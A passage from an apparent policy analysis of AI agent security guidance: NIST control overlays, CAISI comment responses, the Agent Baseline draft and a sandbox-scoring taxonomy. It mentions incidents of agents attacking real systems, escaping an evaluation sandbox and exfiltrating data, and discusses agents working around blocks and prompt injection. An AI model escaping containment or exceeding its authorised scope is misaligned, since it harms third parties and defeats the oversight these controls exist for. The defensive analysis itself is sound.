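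This is a fair description of the document, but a weaker criticism given that the agencies meant to help the frontier industry prevent and respond to its own incidents. Better containment also protects outsiders. Under the practices, laboratories would also open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and share timelines and transcripts with investigators at affected organisations. According to MeriTalk, NIST had planned this as a separate document. NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

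The objection is stronger against government guidance as a whole. A small firm that has never bought an agent can still have one in its systems, and neither the May guidance nor the October practices explains how to recognise it. The firm will see a login, a web request or a newly installed package, often with no sign that an AI was involved.

The second objection is that the four monitoring layers (model, harness, host and network) leave out identity. A deployed agent does much of its work through accounts, tokens and API keys at other companies' services, and those services keep their own records of what each account did. The agent does not write these records, so they remain useful even if it has tampered with everything in its own environment.

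The practices do address credentials elsewhere, calling for least privilege and having operators revoke credentials that an agent has accessed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they also refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the document, although the word rarely appears in it. Mitiga and BeyondTrust both sell security products, so neither is neutral. The omission probably matters less in a laboratory, because an agent in a sealed test should have few outside accounts. It would matter a great deal for the purchasing agent in the May guidance, because misuse of that agent would show up mainly as payments and contract changes under a valid identity. That guidance already told organisations to log changes in identity and privileges. A baseline for deployed agents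 should keep that requirement and add a fifth monitoring layer to the four from October.

The third objection is to the definition of a control incident, which excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a model that someone has deliberately tampered with. Suppose the travel agent from the previous section changes the contact address on an airline account. This is not a control incident if an adversary instructed the agent through a hidden paragraph on a web page, but it may be one if the agent made the change unprompted because that seemed a quick way to finish a booking. The airline receives the same request in both cases. BeyondTrust's expert objects that investigators often cannot know an agent's intention at the time. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions.

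The definition is also hard to apply when operators give mistaken instructions. Anthropic's models had permission to attack targets that their prompt described as simulated, but the targets were real. Whether those attacks were "uninstructed" depends on whether the instruction covered the real machines or only the simulation. A laboratory with an interest in reporting fewer control incidents could choose the interpretation that counts the attacks as instructed.

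Distinguishing prompt injections from uninstructed actions is still useful for working out what to repair. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find the hostile text and determine why it could lead to a harmful action. After an uninstructed action, the operator also has to examine the model's training and every other agent that uses the same model. The immediate response should not depend on the cause, however. A baseline can require the runtime to stop any agent that crosses a boundary and to preserve the evidence, so that investigators can determine the cause later.

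## How NIST derives agent requirements from an existing control catalogue

The October practices give new advice for a new kind of incident. NIST is also taking a slower approach, adapting the controls in its existing catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, to AI systems. It began this project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. An overlay is a set of controls adapted from a general catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans an overlay for agents but has not published it.

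### The catalogue and its baselines

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AC-6, in the access control family, requires least privilege for users and for processes acting on their behalf. Many controls have numbered enhancements that add stricter requirements. For example, SC-7 covers protecting a system's network boundary, and SC-7(5) requires the boundary to refuse traffic by default. Some controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, for details such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. A "discussion" after each control explains it without adding requirements.

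Each organisation needs only part of the catalogue. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, an agency rates the harm that could result from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads information they shouldn't), integrity (someone wrongly alters it) or availability (people can't use it when they need it). The highest of the three ratings sets the system's impact level, which is low, moderate or high. Moderate means that a failure could do serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm. The catalogue's companion volume, SP 800-53B, lists a baseline of controls for each level. US federal agencies must start from these baselines, while other organisations use them by choice or because a contract requires it.

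The baselines assume fairly ordinary computer systems. For other systems, an overlay can add, remove or change controls and set values that the controls leave open. Factories were an earlier use for overlays. A rule that locks users out after several wrong passwords makes sense in an office but could prevent a factory operator from stopping a machine. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), a guide for federal technologists, advises people who manage laboratory or factory systems that they probably need overlays.

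NIST (2025) launched the AI project with a concept paper and a public Slack channel for discussing the work with its staff. It proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The concept paper's agent example is an office assistant that creates calendar entries, according to ExecutiveGov. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of the September executive order, but kept the same five uses. NIST says no organisation is required to use the overlays.

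### From an attack to a control

NIST (2026) describes its drafting method most fully in an annotated outline issued for a workshop in January. The outline covers only predictive AI, which estimates future events from past data, so none of its entries is a requirement for agents. But NIST intends the method for the whole series, so the agent volume will probably follow it unless NIST changes its plans.

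NIST first chooses a use case. The outline has two. In one, a model reads sensor data, predicts which machine parts will fail and creates repair orders. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs.

NIST then takes its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and maps each attack to controls that would prevent or limit it. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, used the example of model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model so that it gives wrong answers or contains a hidden back door. Least privilege (AC-6) reduces the number of accounts that can change the model. A baseline configuration (CM-2) records the model's approved state, and integrity checks (SI-7(1)) detect unexpected changes. The example lists eight more controls and ends with an ellipsis, which suggests the list is incomplete.

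The next step is to compare the controls an organisation already has with the ones its AI system needs, which Pillitteri and Vassilev described in September 2025 as a gap analysis. NIST can't do this for every reader of a public document, so in its January outline it assumes that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption and intends to revisit it.

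Finally, NIST adapts the selected controls to the use case. It can fill in a parameter, change a control's wording, add to its discussion or suggest related controls that the catalogue lacks. It then publishes a draft for comment, and revises earlier volumes as it learns from later ones.

NIST has adapted the controls only lightly so far. The outline's summary table has 11 sample controls, five of them already in the moderate baseline. None of the 11 changes the wording of a requirement, and ten only add discussion. The other, vulnerability scanning (RA-5), fills in a parameter. It calls for a scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model, but the organisation still chooses how often to run routine scans. An assessor who checks the requirements would therefore apply almost the same test to an AI system as to a payroll system. NIST presents the samples as illustrations and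 lists 48 more controls for possible inclusion, so the finished overlay may be stricter.

The assumption about the moderate baseline would be riskier for agents. The baseline includes SC-39, process isolation, which only requires a separate execution domain for each process. An ordinary operating system can meet it by giving each program its own memory. A coding agent's commands also have their own memory, but they can still delete the developer's other projects. Because a company can comply with SC-39 without a sandbox, an agent overlay would have to rewrite the control or add one for sandboxes.

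### The least-privilege entry

Every overlay entry has the same fields. The table shows how the outline fills them in for AC-6.

| Field | Purpose | Draft entry for AC-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Control ID and name | Points to the text in SP 800-53 | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| Selected in the moderate baseline | Shows whether the organisation should already have it | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase | Training, deployment, maintenance or continuous | Continuous |
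| Assumptions | Conditions that the entry takes for granted | The organisation's general identity system may handle access to the AI system |
| Control tailoring | Parameters, changed wording, discussion, related controls or references | Discussion only |
| Relevant attacks | Codes from NIST's taxonomy | Two codes for poisoning attacks |

In the discussion, NIST asks organisations to identify the minimum access that users, services, models and data pipelines need. It applies least privilege to "non-human identities", such as AI agents. It asks organisations to consider giving each training pipeline, prediction service and monitoring agent its own identity, and to restrict service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. In the recruitment case, the account that runs the screening model could read current applications and the model file but not the payroll database.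 NIST expects these permissions to change over the system's life.

The entry's stated aim is to make the model available only to authorised people, so it mainly protects the model from outsiders. An agent overlay also has to protect everything else from the model. NIST's tenets for agent identity already cover most of what an agent entry for AC-6 would need. The attack codes would also have to change because, for most companies that run agents, poisoning is a smaller concern than prompt injection or a model that takes a shortcut.

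### Progress against the timetable

NIST originally hoped to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Instead, it published the outline on 8 January 2026, with comments due by 13 February. NIST then aimed to publish two drafts by June 2026, NISTIR 8605 on the method and NISTIR 8605A on predictive AI.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed neither draft on 2 December 2026, five months after they were due. The newest document there was the January outline.

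The agent volume, NISTIR 8605D, will cover both single agents and groups of agents. It is planned for release last, after the volumes on generative AI and on developers. NIST gave no separate date for it, but planned to issue the later drafts during 2026 and 2027 and finish the whole series in 2027, if it has the resources. With the first overlay still unpublished, a final agent overlay in 2027 looks optimistic. NIST still seems interested in the subject despite the delay, since it published two other sets of guidance on agents in October 2026.

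### A possible entry for an agent's network boundary

The method is still clear enough to try on an agent. The entry below applies it to SC-7, the boundary protection control, using the enhancement that denies traffic by default.

```
AUTHOR'S ILLUSTRATION, NOT NIST TEXT

CONTROL      SC-07(05), Boundary Protection |
             Deny by Default, Allow by Exception
BASELINE     In the moderate baseline: yes
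PHASE        Continuous, including tests before release
ASSUMPTION   All traffic from the runtime, including traffic from
             tools outside the sandbox, goes through one logged
             gateway
PARAMETER    Systems covered: every runtime in which an agent can
             run code or call tools
ADDED TEXT   For each approved destination, the organisation lists
             the accounts and operations that the task needs. The
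             gateway refuses all others.
ATTACKS      Indirect prompt injection; compromise of connected
             resources
TEST         With the agent's privileges, a script
             1. contacts an unapproved server by name and address
             2. tries to send data out in a DNS lookup
             3. uploads a marked file to an approved service,
                using a key for an unapproved account
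             4. repeats 1 to 3 through each tool outside the sandbox
             5. makes one permitted request
             Pass: 1 to 4 fail and appear in the gateway's log,
             and 5 succeeds.
```

The parameter fills a blank that SC-7(5) already provides for specifying the systems it covers. The added text changes the requirement itself, because the existing one would not have stopped the contracts in the first section from leaving through an approved storage service. The drawback is that the gateway must decrypt traffic and read each request to recognise the account or operation, which may expose personal data that it would otherwise have passed on unread.

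The assumption needs the closest checking. A company may have an excellent gateway for its office network while its agent's tool server connects to the Internet by another route. The fourth step of the test checks for such routes. It also reflects a concern raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants said isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. The fifth step is needed because a failed gateway would block everything and so pass the first four.

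NIST's format has no field for a test, so assessors use a separate volume, SP 800-53A, which lets them examine documents, interview staff or test the mechanism. Checking the settings is enough for many controls but not for an agent's boundary, since OpenAI's evaluation in July was also supposed to be isolated. An agent overlay should therefore identify which entries need a live test.

### What CAISI asked, and two different answers

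On the day the outline appeared, CAISI used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public for concrete examples and case studies of agent security. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

The questions fell into five groups: threats, security practices, assessment, deployment environments, and further needs such as research. Several relate directly to the overlays. CAISI asked which existing guidelines are most relevant, how widely companies follow them, and whether some established practices are unsuitable for agents. It also asked how well anyone can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and whether monitoring raises legal or privacy problems. It marked nine questions as priorities for respondents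 with little time. Comments closed on 9 March. The notice says that the answers may inform technical guidelines but doesn't mention the overlay project by name.

*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute review of the filings (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), counts more than 80 substantive comments and finds that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, rather than build a new one. CAISI's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) also found wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting to agents.

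This supports the overlay method, though counting filings doesn't test whether the method works. Many of the comments came from technology companies and their trade associations, and a firm that has already paid to comply with SP 800-53 has an obvious reason to want more guidance based on it. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST against guidance that assumes the resources of the largest cloud companies. The warning also applies to the moderate baseline, since a ten-person firm may run an agent without having most of the controls that the overlay assumes are already in place.

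Two responses from outside the industry show how much room there is within the general agreement. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He accepts SP 800-53 as a foundation but finds three gaps in it and similar frameworks:

- They assume a fixed set of ways to attack a system and predictable outputs for given inputs, whereas an agent's behaviour can change with any text it reads.
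- They don't settle whose instructions prevail when the user, the developer, the platform and other agents disagree.
- They don't cover harm that arises from many agents interacting, even if each one complies on its own.

Mallah wants NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified them. He says fixed controls outside the model should come first, with AI monitors only as a supplement. Agents should not be able to start more than an approved number of further agents, and a person should authorise any action that can't be undone. He also wants assessors with no commercial interest in the product, and mandatory incident reports above a certain level of capability or scale, because companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. He filed these recommendations in March, and the Hugging Face breach four months later is a good example of his third gap.

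*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, first proposes a standard system of credentials to decide which users get access to the most powerful hacking capabilities, based on expertise, traceability and internal controls. AI companies already run such programmes, but each has its own opaque criteria, and approval by one company doesn't carry over to another. The paper also proposes treating oversight of running agents as a separate technical layer, with a common format for reporting incidents and near-misses, including blocked attempts. It also suggests "risk budgets" that cap an agent's total exposure over a long task. For example, a purchasing agent might be free to approve any single order under €500 but have to stop once its orders for the day reach €5,000.

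Some of these ideas would fit into an overlay more easily than others. A format for recording blocked attempts fits the catalogue's existing audit controls, and a risk budget could become a parameter. Limits on starting new agents would probably need a new control. Credentials for hacking capabilities mainly concern the companies that supply the models, whereas the agent overlay is for organisations that use them. Mandatory reporting needs a law or a contract because overlays are voluntary.

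The two responses propose different remedies for the same danger: an agent that departs from its purpose while using valid credentials and legitimate permissions. The Foundation for American Innovation wants oversight that catches such an agent. Mallah calls it a "synthetic insider" and says it could gather data and access through a series of steps that are each allowed.

### Reuse and its blind spot

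The case for reuse is largely practical. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many organisations already implement SP 800-53 controls and have the processes to assess them. A security team can add an agent to its existing inventory, its auditor can start from known procedures, and a purchasing department can cite a control number in a contract. NIST also plans to publish the overlays in machine-readable formats, which would let software track them. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, likewise chose to reuse its own catalogue in April 2026. The announcement, published by Zawya as *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, presents the lack of a new framework as an advantage. Two security vendors co-wrote the guides, so the choice is evidence of demand for this approach but does not show that the results are good.

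Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, insurers and federal buyers to treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, even if it is voluntary. Mistakes in an easily adopted overlay would then be hard to correct, and a design that NIST happened to favour could become a barrier for competitors. These risks are another reason to state requirements as outcomes.

The more serious problem is harm done with valid access. The overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which can leave out harms such as unfair rejection. In NIST's own recruitment case, the screening model could reject qualified applicants because of the schools they attended. They would lose their chance at a job even though nobody had stolen or altered any data and the system was running normally. The outline mentions bias in the entry on impact analyses (CM-4), but only as something to check when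 the configuration changes. A model that was biased from the first day would not trigger that check.

Agents make such cases more common because they act. An agent that uses its own email account to send the police a false tip has breached no one's confidentiality and shut nothing down. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The October practices partly address this with a new term, "control incident", but they are a separate document from the catalogue.

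The catalogue itself is less limited than this suggests. AC-6 reduces what any insider can do, and AC-5 separates duties, so that the person who prepares a payment can't also approve it. Both also limit an agent with valid access. The weakness is in the drafting method, whose second step starts from a taxonomy of attacks. If an agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, that isn't an attack, so the mapping may never lead drafters to AC-5.

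NIST could fix this within its current method. Alongside the taxonomy of attacks, it could keep a list of harmful actions that an agent might take with valid permissions, such as paying the wrong supplier, contacting an outsider or deleting the last backup. It could then map each action to controls. If the catalogue has no suitable control, drafters can add one, and NIST has invited reviewers to propose additions.

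### The privacy controls

SP 800-53 also contains privacy controls, and the outline proposes several for the predictive overlay: obtaining consent (PT-4), giving extra protection to specific categories of personal data (PT-7), limiting personal data in testing, training and research (SI-12(2)), checking the quality of personal data (SI-18), and removing identities from data (SI-19). These controls can restrict how an organisation uses data it holds legitimately, so they address some of the harm that a focus on attackers would miss.

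The most useful control for an agent runtime may be PT-3(1), which attaches tags to personal data stating the purposes for which the organisation may process it. A policy engine could read the tags before each tool call. At the hospital in the first section, the agent could open a referral letter tagged for treatment to sort it, but the engine would block the agent from opening the same letter for a fundraising task. This works only if someone has tagged the data correctly and the runtime can identify the task's real purpose.

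The catalogue's control AU-3(3) would cover the hospital's log, because it limits the personal data in audit records to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment. The outline's list omits this control, but an agent overlay should include it. The organisation may not already have such controls, since NIST assumes only that it has the moderate security baseline, and SP 800-53B keeps the privacy baseline separate.

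Privacy controls still cover only one group of rights. In the recruitment case, SI-18 would help ensure that an applicant's record is accurate, but it would not reveal that the model had used accurate records to reject people unfairly.

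## Two community drafts, on minimum outcomes and on scoring sandboxes

NIST is adapting controls that it wrote for ordinary computer systems, while two community drafts were designed for agents from the start. On 30 July 2026, Docker, Keycard and Snyk, which sell security products for agents, published Agent Baseline, a draft list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve for the agents it runs. The agent sandbox taxonomy, an open-source project from March 2026, grades a sandbox's strength at each of seven layers. Agent Baseline covers more of what an organisation has to do, while the taxonomy makes it easier to compare products.

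### Outcomes instead of product types

Six people from the three companies wrote Agent Baseline. The full text, *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents* by Familusi, Manning and colleagues, groups 35 controls under six outcomes.

| Outcome | Controls | What the organisation should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | 7 | List its agents, with their owners, purposes, components and access |
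| Constrain | 4 | Keep unapproved agents and components from running, and limit what approved ones can reach |
| Authorize | 9 | Tie each consequential action to an agent, a task, and a person or approved purpose |
| Observe | 6 | Reconstruct a run from the original request to its effects |
| Validate | 4 | Test agents, their components and the work they produce |
| Respond | 5 | Stop an agent, withdraw its authority and find out what it affected |

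The draft is organised this way because buyers learn very little from product names. *The Agent Baseline* (Huszcza, 2026), a post by one of the drafters at Snyk, compares two products both sold as "agent governance". One inspects the network traffic leaving an agent, and the other issues the agent short-lived credentials. A company could buy both and still never test how its agent behaves under attack. If it checks the products against the six outcomes, it will see that neither covers the Validate outcome.

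The draft is most original in its treatment of components. Many agents load "skills", which are text files with instructions for a type of job. Copying a file into a particular folder is often enough to add one. Nobody installs or deploys anything, so the company's usual security check never runs. Familusi and colleagues therefore want one check when a component becomes available to the agent and another when the agent loads it. If a skill turns out to be malicious, the company has to block it everywhere, because deleting one copy leaves the others in use.

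### Two requirements in full

Control CON-03 requires the organisation to run the agent's code and tools behind an isolation boundary that suits the risk and separates them from the host machine, unrelated projects, credentials and other workloads. Within the boundary, least privilege applies to files, network access, credential delivery, computing power, running time, the number of processes, and whatever persists afterwards.

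The accompanying advice on network access and credentials is close to NVIDIA's. It goes further by calling for the organisation to reset or destroy the environment after each task, and for the sandbox to refuse access if it can't verify the source of its policy.

An assessor could test most of this with a script like the one in the first section. CON-03 is harder to test because it requires only a "risk-appropriate" boundary. For the online shop's bug fix, one company might consider a container appropriate while another insists on a microVM, and both could claim to meet the control.

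Control RES-01 requires the organisation to halt an agent, prevent it from starting new work, and revoke its active credentials, permits, delegated grants and sessions, all within a period that suits the potential impact. Familusi and colleagues advise blocking new jobs at their source, halting current runs, and then following the record of delegations to find every grant the agent passed on.

A fair test of RES-01 would start an agent that obtains a token, opens a session with a test service, delegates work to a second agent and leaves a job in the queue. The assessor would order a stop and then keep trying the token, the session, the second agent's credentials and the queued job until all failed. The real stopping time is the last time any of them worked. Agentpedia (2026), a guide site for developers, gives an example in which the agent's process stops but its token works for another 60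 minutes. A company that checked only the process would wrongly record a pass.

The organisation also sets its own deadline under RES-01. An assessor can therefore check whether the organisation met that deadline, but the control doesn't limit how long the deadline can be. The blanks in NIST's catalogue have the same weakness.

The draft describes the evidence expected for each outcome, but an assessor would still have to write most of the tests. Part of the entry for Constrain, for example, is "agent capabilities constrained", which repeats the requirement. According to Agentpedia, the project's rules call for contributors to state the evidence for each control, but at the end of July the published control records did not include a complete format for it.

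### Stopping in stages

Familusi and colleagues recommend stopping an agent completely only when milder measures would leave an unacceptable risk. They argue that an agent told only "no" will probably look for a way around the block, so it should also be told why a policy blocked its action and how to request permission properly. If it keeps trying, the organisation can reduce its access while a person decides what to do.

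This is sensible for an agent that has misunderstood its limits, but riskier for one that a hostile web page has taken over, because the explanation might help the agent write a more convincing request for the same access. The approver should therefore treat the agent's reasons as unverified.

Stopping an agent can also leave essential work undone. RES-04 calls for a fallback that doesn't use an agent, such as a written manual procedure. When it registers the agent, the organisation should decide which tasks need a fallback, since it may not have time during an incident. Huszcza expects such fallbacks to be missing almost everywhere.

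### Accurate limits on the wrong task

*Agent Baseline*, a post for Keycard by another drafter, Potrec, applies the six outcomes to the summer's incidents. In the incident where the prompt described an offline simulation, Discover should have revealed that the machine could reach the Internet, and Constrain should have closed the connection. The evaluators should also have authorised specific targets, since being able to reach a system doesn't make it part of an agent's task.

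Potrec acknowledges that Agent Baseline takes the organisation's intent as given. If someone writes "capture the flag" without specifying where, the controls will accurately enforce an instruction that has no limits. An assessor could find every control working and still miss that the task should not have been approved in that form. A baseline could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to review the scope of high-risk tasks before the agent starts.

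### What happened after the comments closed

Public comment ran until 30 September 2026. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) asked for suggestions of missing controls, experience implementing the draft, and evidence that a control was ineffective or too burdensome.

The draft drew useful criticism within days. When the companies presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August, an attendee who had read it said she still didn't know what to do on Monday. Huszcza accepted the point. The draft had no maturity model (a set of stages for an organisation to work through) and did not set different priorities for different types of agent.

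His post suggests where to start for three kinds of agent. For coding agents on developers' machines, he would start with Constrain, because an inventory achieves little if the machine enforces no limits. For an internal agent that many employees share, he would start with Authorize, because otherwise one employee's request may use another's access. For an agent that handles customers and transactions, he would start with Respond and Validate. These priorities are reasonable, but they are one drafter's advice and not part of the draft.

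In October, the project published a second document, a reference architecture for "software factories", in which agents change code and run tests before a person reviews the result. Gooding (2026), in *Agent Baseline Publishes Security Reference Architecture for Software Factories*, describes four boundaries enforced outside the agent. Aleyner (2026), in *From baseline to Secure Software Factory*, adds that the architecture has a three-level maturity model. This partly answers the criticism from Black Hat, but only for software factories, and Huszcza wrote in August that very few companies operate one.

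Aleyner's announcement of 21 October does not mention a final version 1.0 of Agent Baseline or explain how the comments changed the July draft. Agentpedia reports that the project calls the draft neither a standard nor a conformance programme, so nobody can properly claim to be "Agent Baseline compliant". But a supporter quoted in Aleyner's post says that Agent Baseline "sets the standard" for agents.

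Even the control numbers may change. Huszcza calls them permanent and suggests citing them in audits and contracts, but Agentpedia reports that the project promises to keep the numbers fixed only from the final version 1.0. Until then, a contract that cites AUT-04 should also name the exact draft version.

### How the taxonomy measures strength

The agent sandbox taxonomy addresses the narrower question of what it means to call a product "sandboxed". *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a post by the project's creator, introduces seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, the actions an agent may take, and audit. When the post was published, the project had scored 26 products and marked version 1.0 as pending community review.

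The detailed scoring guide, which aliathiullah republished as *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines five levels of strength. The examples below are for the network layer.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces a limit | The agent can contact any address |
| 1, cooperative | The agent's code can ignore the limit | A setting tells programs to use a proxy, but they can also connect directly |
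| 2, software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit, and an operator can change it at any time | A redirect sends all traffic through a filtering proxy |
| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and even the operator can't loosen it during the session | The kernel refuses connections to unlisted addresses |
| 4, structural | The sandbox does not contain the resource at all | The sandbox has no network device |

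The distinction between levels 1 and 2 is the most useful for a buyer. A product with an elaborate proxy still scores 1 if programs can bypass the proxy. A list of forbidden commands also scores 1, since an agent can usually do the same thing with a different command. For compute isolation, an ordinary container scores 2, gVisor 3 and a microVM 4.

Granularity measures how finely someone can set the limit. A score of 0 means no control, 1 means an on/off switch, 2 means a list of allowed or blocked items, and 3 means rules that examine each request. The guide writes the two scores together, so a network filter with strength 3 and granularity 2 appears as 3.2.

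A higher strength score does not always mean better protection. A kernel filter that checks only addresses scores 3.2, while a proxy that decrypts and inspects requests may score 2.3. But only the proxy could have stopped the contracts in the first section from leaving through an approved storage service, because it can check whose key the request carries.

### Two invented sandboxes

Suppose the online shop is choosing between two fictional sandbox products for its coding agent. Their scores come from the taxonomy's reference tables.

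| Layer | Sandbox A | Sandbox B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4.1, microVM | 3.1, namespaces with seccomp and Landlock |
| Resource limits | 4.2, fixed by the virtual machine | 3.2, cgroups |
| Files | 4.1, separate disk | 3.2, only the project folder |
| Network | 0.0, no restriction | 3.2, kernel filter with a list of addresses |
| Credentials | 2.2, only approved variables | 2.2, only approved variables |
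| Actions | 2.3, policy engine | 2.3, policy engine |
| Audit | 3.3, full telemetry | 2.2, log of every command |
| **Average strength** | **2.7** | **2.6** |

Sandbox A has the higher average even though it has no network boundary. A malicious package could send the shop's source code, and any key among the approved variables, to any address on the Internet. The policy engine checks the agent's structured actions and may not detect a connection that the package opens itself. The audit log would record the theft only after the data had left.

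The taxonomy displays all seven scores instead of averaging them, and derives a verdict for each threat from the layers that matter. Protection against data theft requires a strength of at least 2 for files, network and credentials. Sandbox B meets all three thresholds, so the guide would mark the threat as addressed. Sandbox A would get "partial", which is generous for a sandbox from which data can leave in a single request. The guide describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials as the most common setup, but gives no figures to support this.

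Averages would probably return once purchasing departments started using the scores, because a single number is easier to rank. A baseline should therefore set a minimum for each layer, and also one for granularity, since the taxonomy's threat verdicts are based only on strength. The taxonomy counts Sandbox B as protected against data theft, even though its network filter would have let the same contracts out.

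The advice on combining products has a similar problem. The taxonomy recommends taking the higher score at each layer, so that one product's proxy makes up for another's open network. This works only if the second product can observe what happens inside the first. In the case described earlier, Anthropic's virtual machine kept out customers' monitoring software. The combined audit score would have been high even though the software could record very little. An assessor should therefore test the products together.

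### Why a high score is not a test result

Most of the published scores come from documentation. The scoring guide distinguishes four kinds of evidence: hands-on tests, source code, official documents, and inference from sources such as marketing pages. It warns that a preliminary score card "should not be treated as a security audit". Scores also reflect what a product can do when configured, with only a note if the protection is off by default, so a product that scores 3 may provide only level 0 protection to a buyer who never changes the settings.

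The project supplies a program that people can run inside a sandbox to check the claims made about it. For example, the program tries direct network connections and tests whether it could open protected files for writing. This is much better than relying on marketing material, but the program can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it misidentifies some lightweight virtual machines as ordinary processes. It checks how the sandbox is set up but doesn't try to break it.

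In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, tried to score the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Public reports described the isolation only as strong and did not cover resource limits or files. He gave the network boundary a 2 because all permitted traffic went through one proxy, but the boundary failed through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy.

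He sees this as the weakness described at level 2, but that weakness is that an operator can change the rules. A proxy that the kernel redirects traffic to scores 3 and could have had the same flaw. The strength score describes where the enforcement sits and who can change it, not how well the enforcing software is written.

Level 4 does not guarantee security either. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox earns the top score, but that design can still fail. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes on 30 November 2026, since fixed, that exposed keys the design was meant to protect. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment than into its other defences for agents, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

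The Coder executive identifies two further gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for responding to a containment failure, such as by shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials. Its audit layer also doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches someone. Agent Baseline's Respond controls would cover much of the first gap. A standard could combine the two drafts by setting minimum scores for each class of sandbox, adding the Respond controls, and requiring a live test of both.

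### More metrics, and real attacks

Other texts on agent security include the Agent Control Standard and guidelines from Tencent Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by engineers at China Mobile, takes the graded approach further. It defines four main dimensions and 55 metrics that cover an agent's whole life cycle. It also includes tests in which attackers and defenders compete, which could provide the evidence of resistance to attack that an architectural score lacks.

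Few buyers will read all 55 metrics, so the temptation to reduce them to one number is even stronger than with seven layers. The text is also only an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Its intended status is "informational", so even a published version would not be an Internet standard.

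### When the authors sell the controls

All three companies behind Agent Baseline sell products that fit parts of it. Docker's sandboxes fall under Constrain, and Keycard's identities and delegated access for agents fall under Authorize. Help Net Security's *Keycard helps developers secure autonomous AI agents with scoped access* (2026) describes a product that narrows permissions each time one agent delegates to another, much as control AUT-03 requires. Five weeks before the draft appeared, Snyk launched a product that governs coding agents' tools, actions and output, according to SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026).

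The controls may still be sound despite the overlap. These companies see how developers use agents, and the warning about skills that arrive by copying a file probably comes from that experience. InfoQ's *Docker Urges Isolation and Governance for AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that Docker considers isolation and governance the main defences, ahead of improvements to the model. Docker sells both, but the academic researchers and government agencies in earlier sections, who have nothing to sell, also want limits outside the model.

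A vendor's influence is more likely to show in emphasis and choice of method. According to Agentpedia, the project discloses that the Discover, Observe and Respond outcomes are less developed than those closer to the companies' products. The number of controls does not reflect this difference, since Discover has seven and Constrain only four.

CON-04 requires an organisation to grant agents access through centrally governed profiles, and it is the only one of the 35 controls that uses the word "shall". It prescribes a method rather than an outcome, so a developer who wrote a strict policy for her own laptop would fail the control, however well her sandbox worked. Docker sells a central control layer for managing what agents can access. The wording may be an editing accident, and central profiles make sense in a large company, but a vendor-neutral baseline should also accept other ways of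 enforcing the same limits.

Potrec points out that none of the three companies currently covers all six outcomes. This gives some protection against a draft that describes a single product, but the reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a buyer who wants all six outcomes has a reason to buy from several of the companies.

Open comment can correct some of these problems. Anyone could object publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the open licences let others publish a modified version. The criticism at Black Hat shows that the drafters listened to at least one reader. But they decided which comments to accept, and people who run agents at small firms rarely have time to review 35 controls. The new companies that Aleyner names as authors of the October architecture (Socket, Tessl, Tracebit, Browserbase and Tailscale) are all technology suppliers. Security leaders at banks and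 insurers contributed through conversations but are not named as authors.

Adding more vendors can balance their interests against one another but still leave customers and the people whose data an agent handles unrepresented. A formal standards body would at least have to follow a set procedure for comments and votes. Agent Baseline could get some of the same benefit by including customers among its drafters and publishing the reason for accepting or rejecting each objection.

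## Human-rights review of Internet protocols

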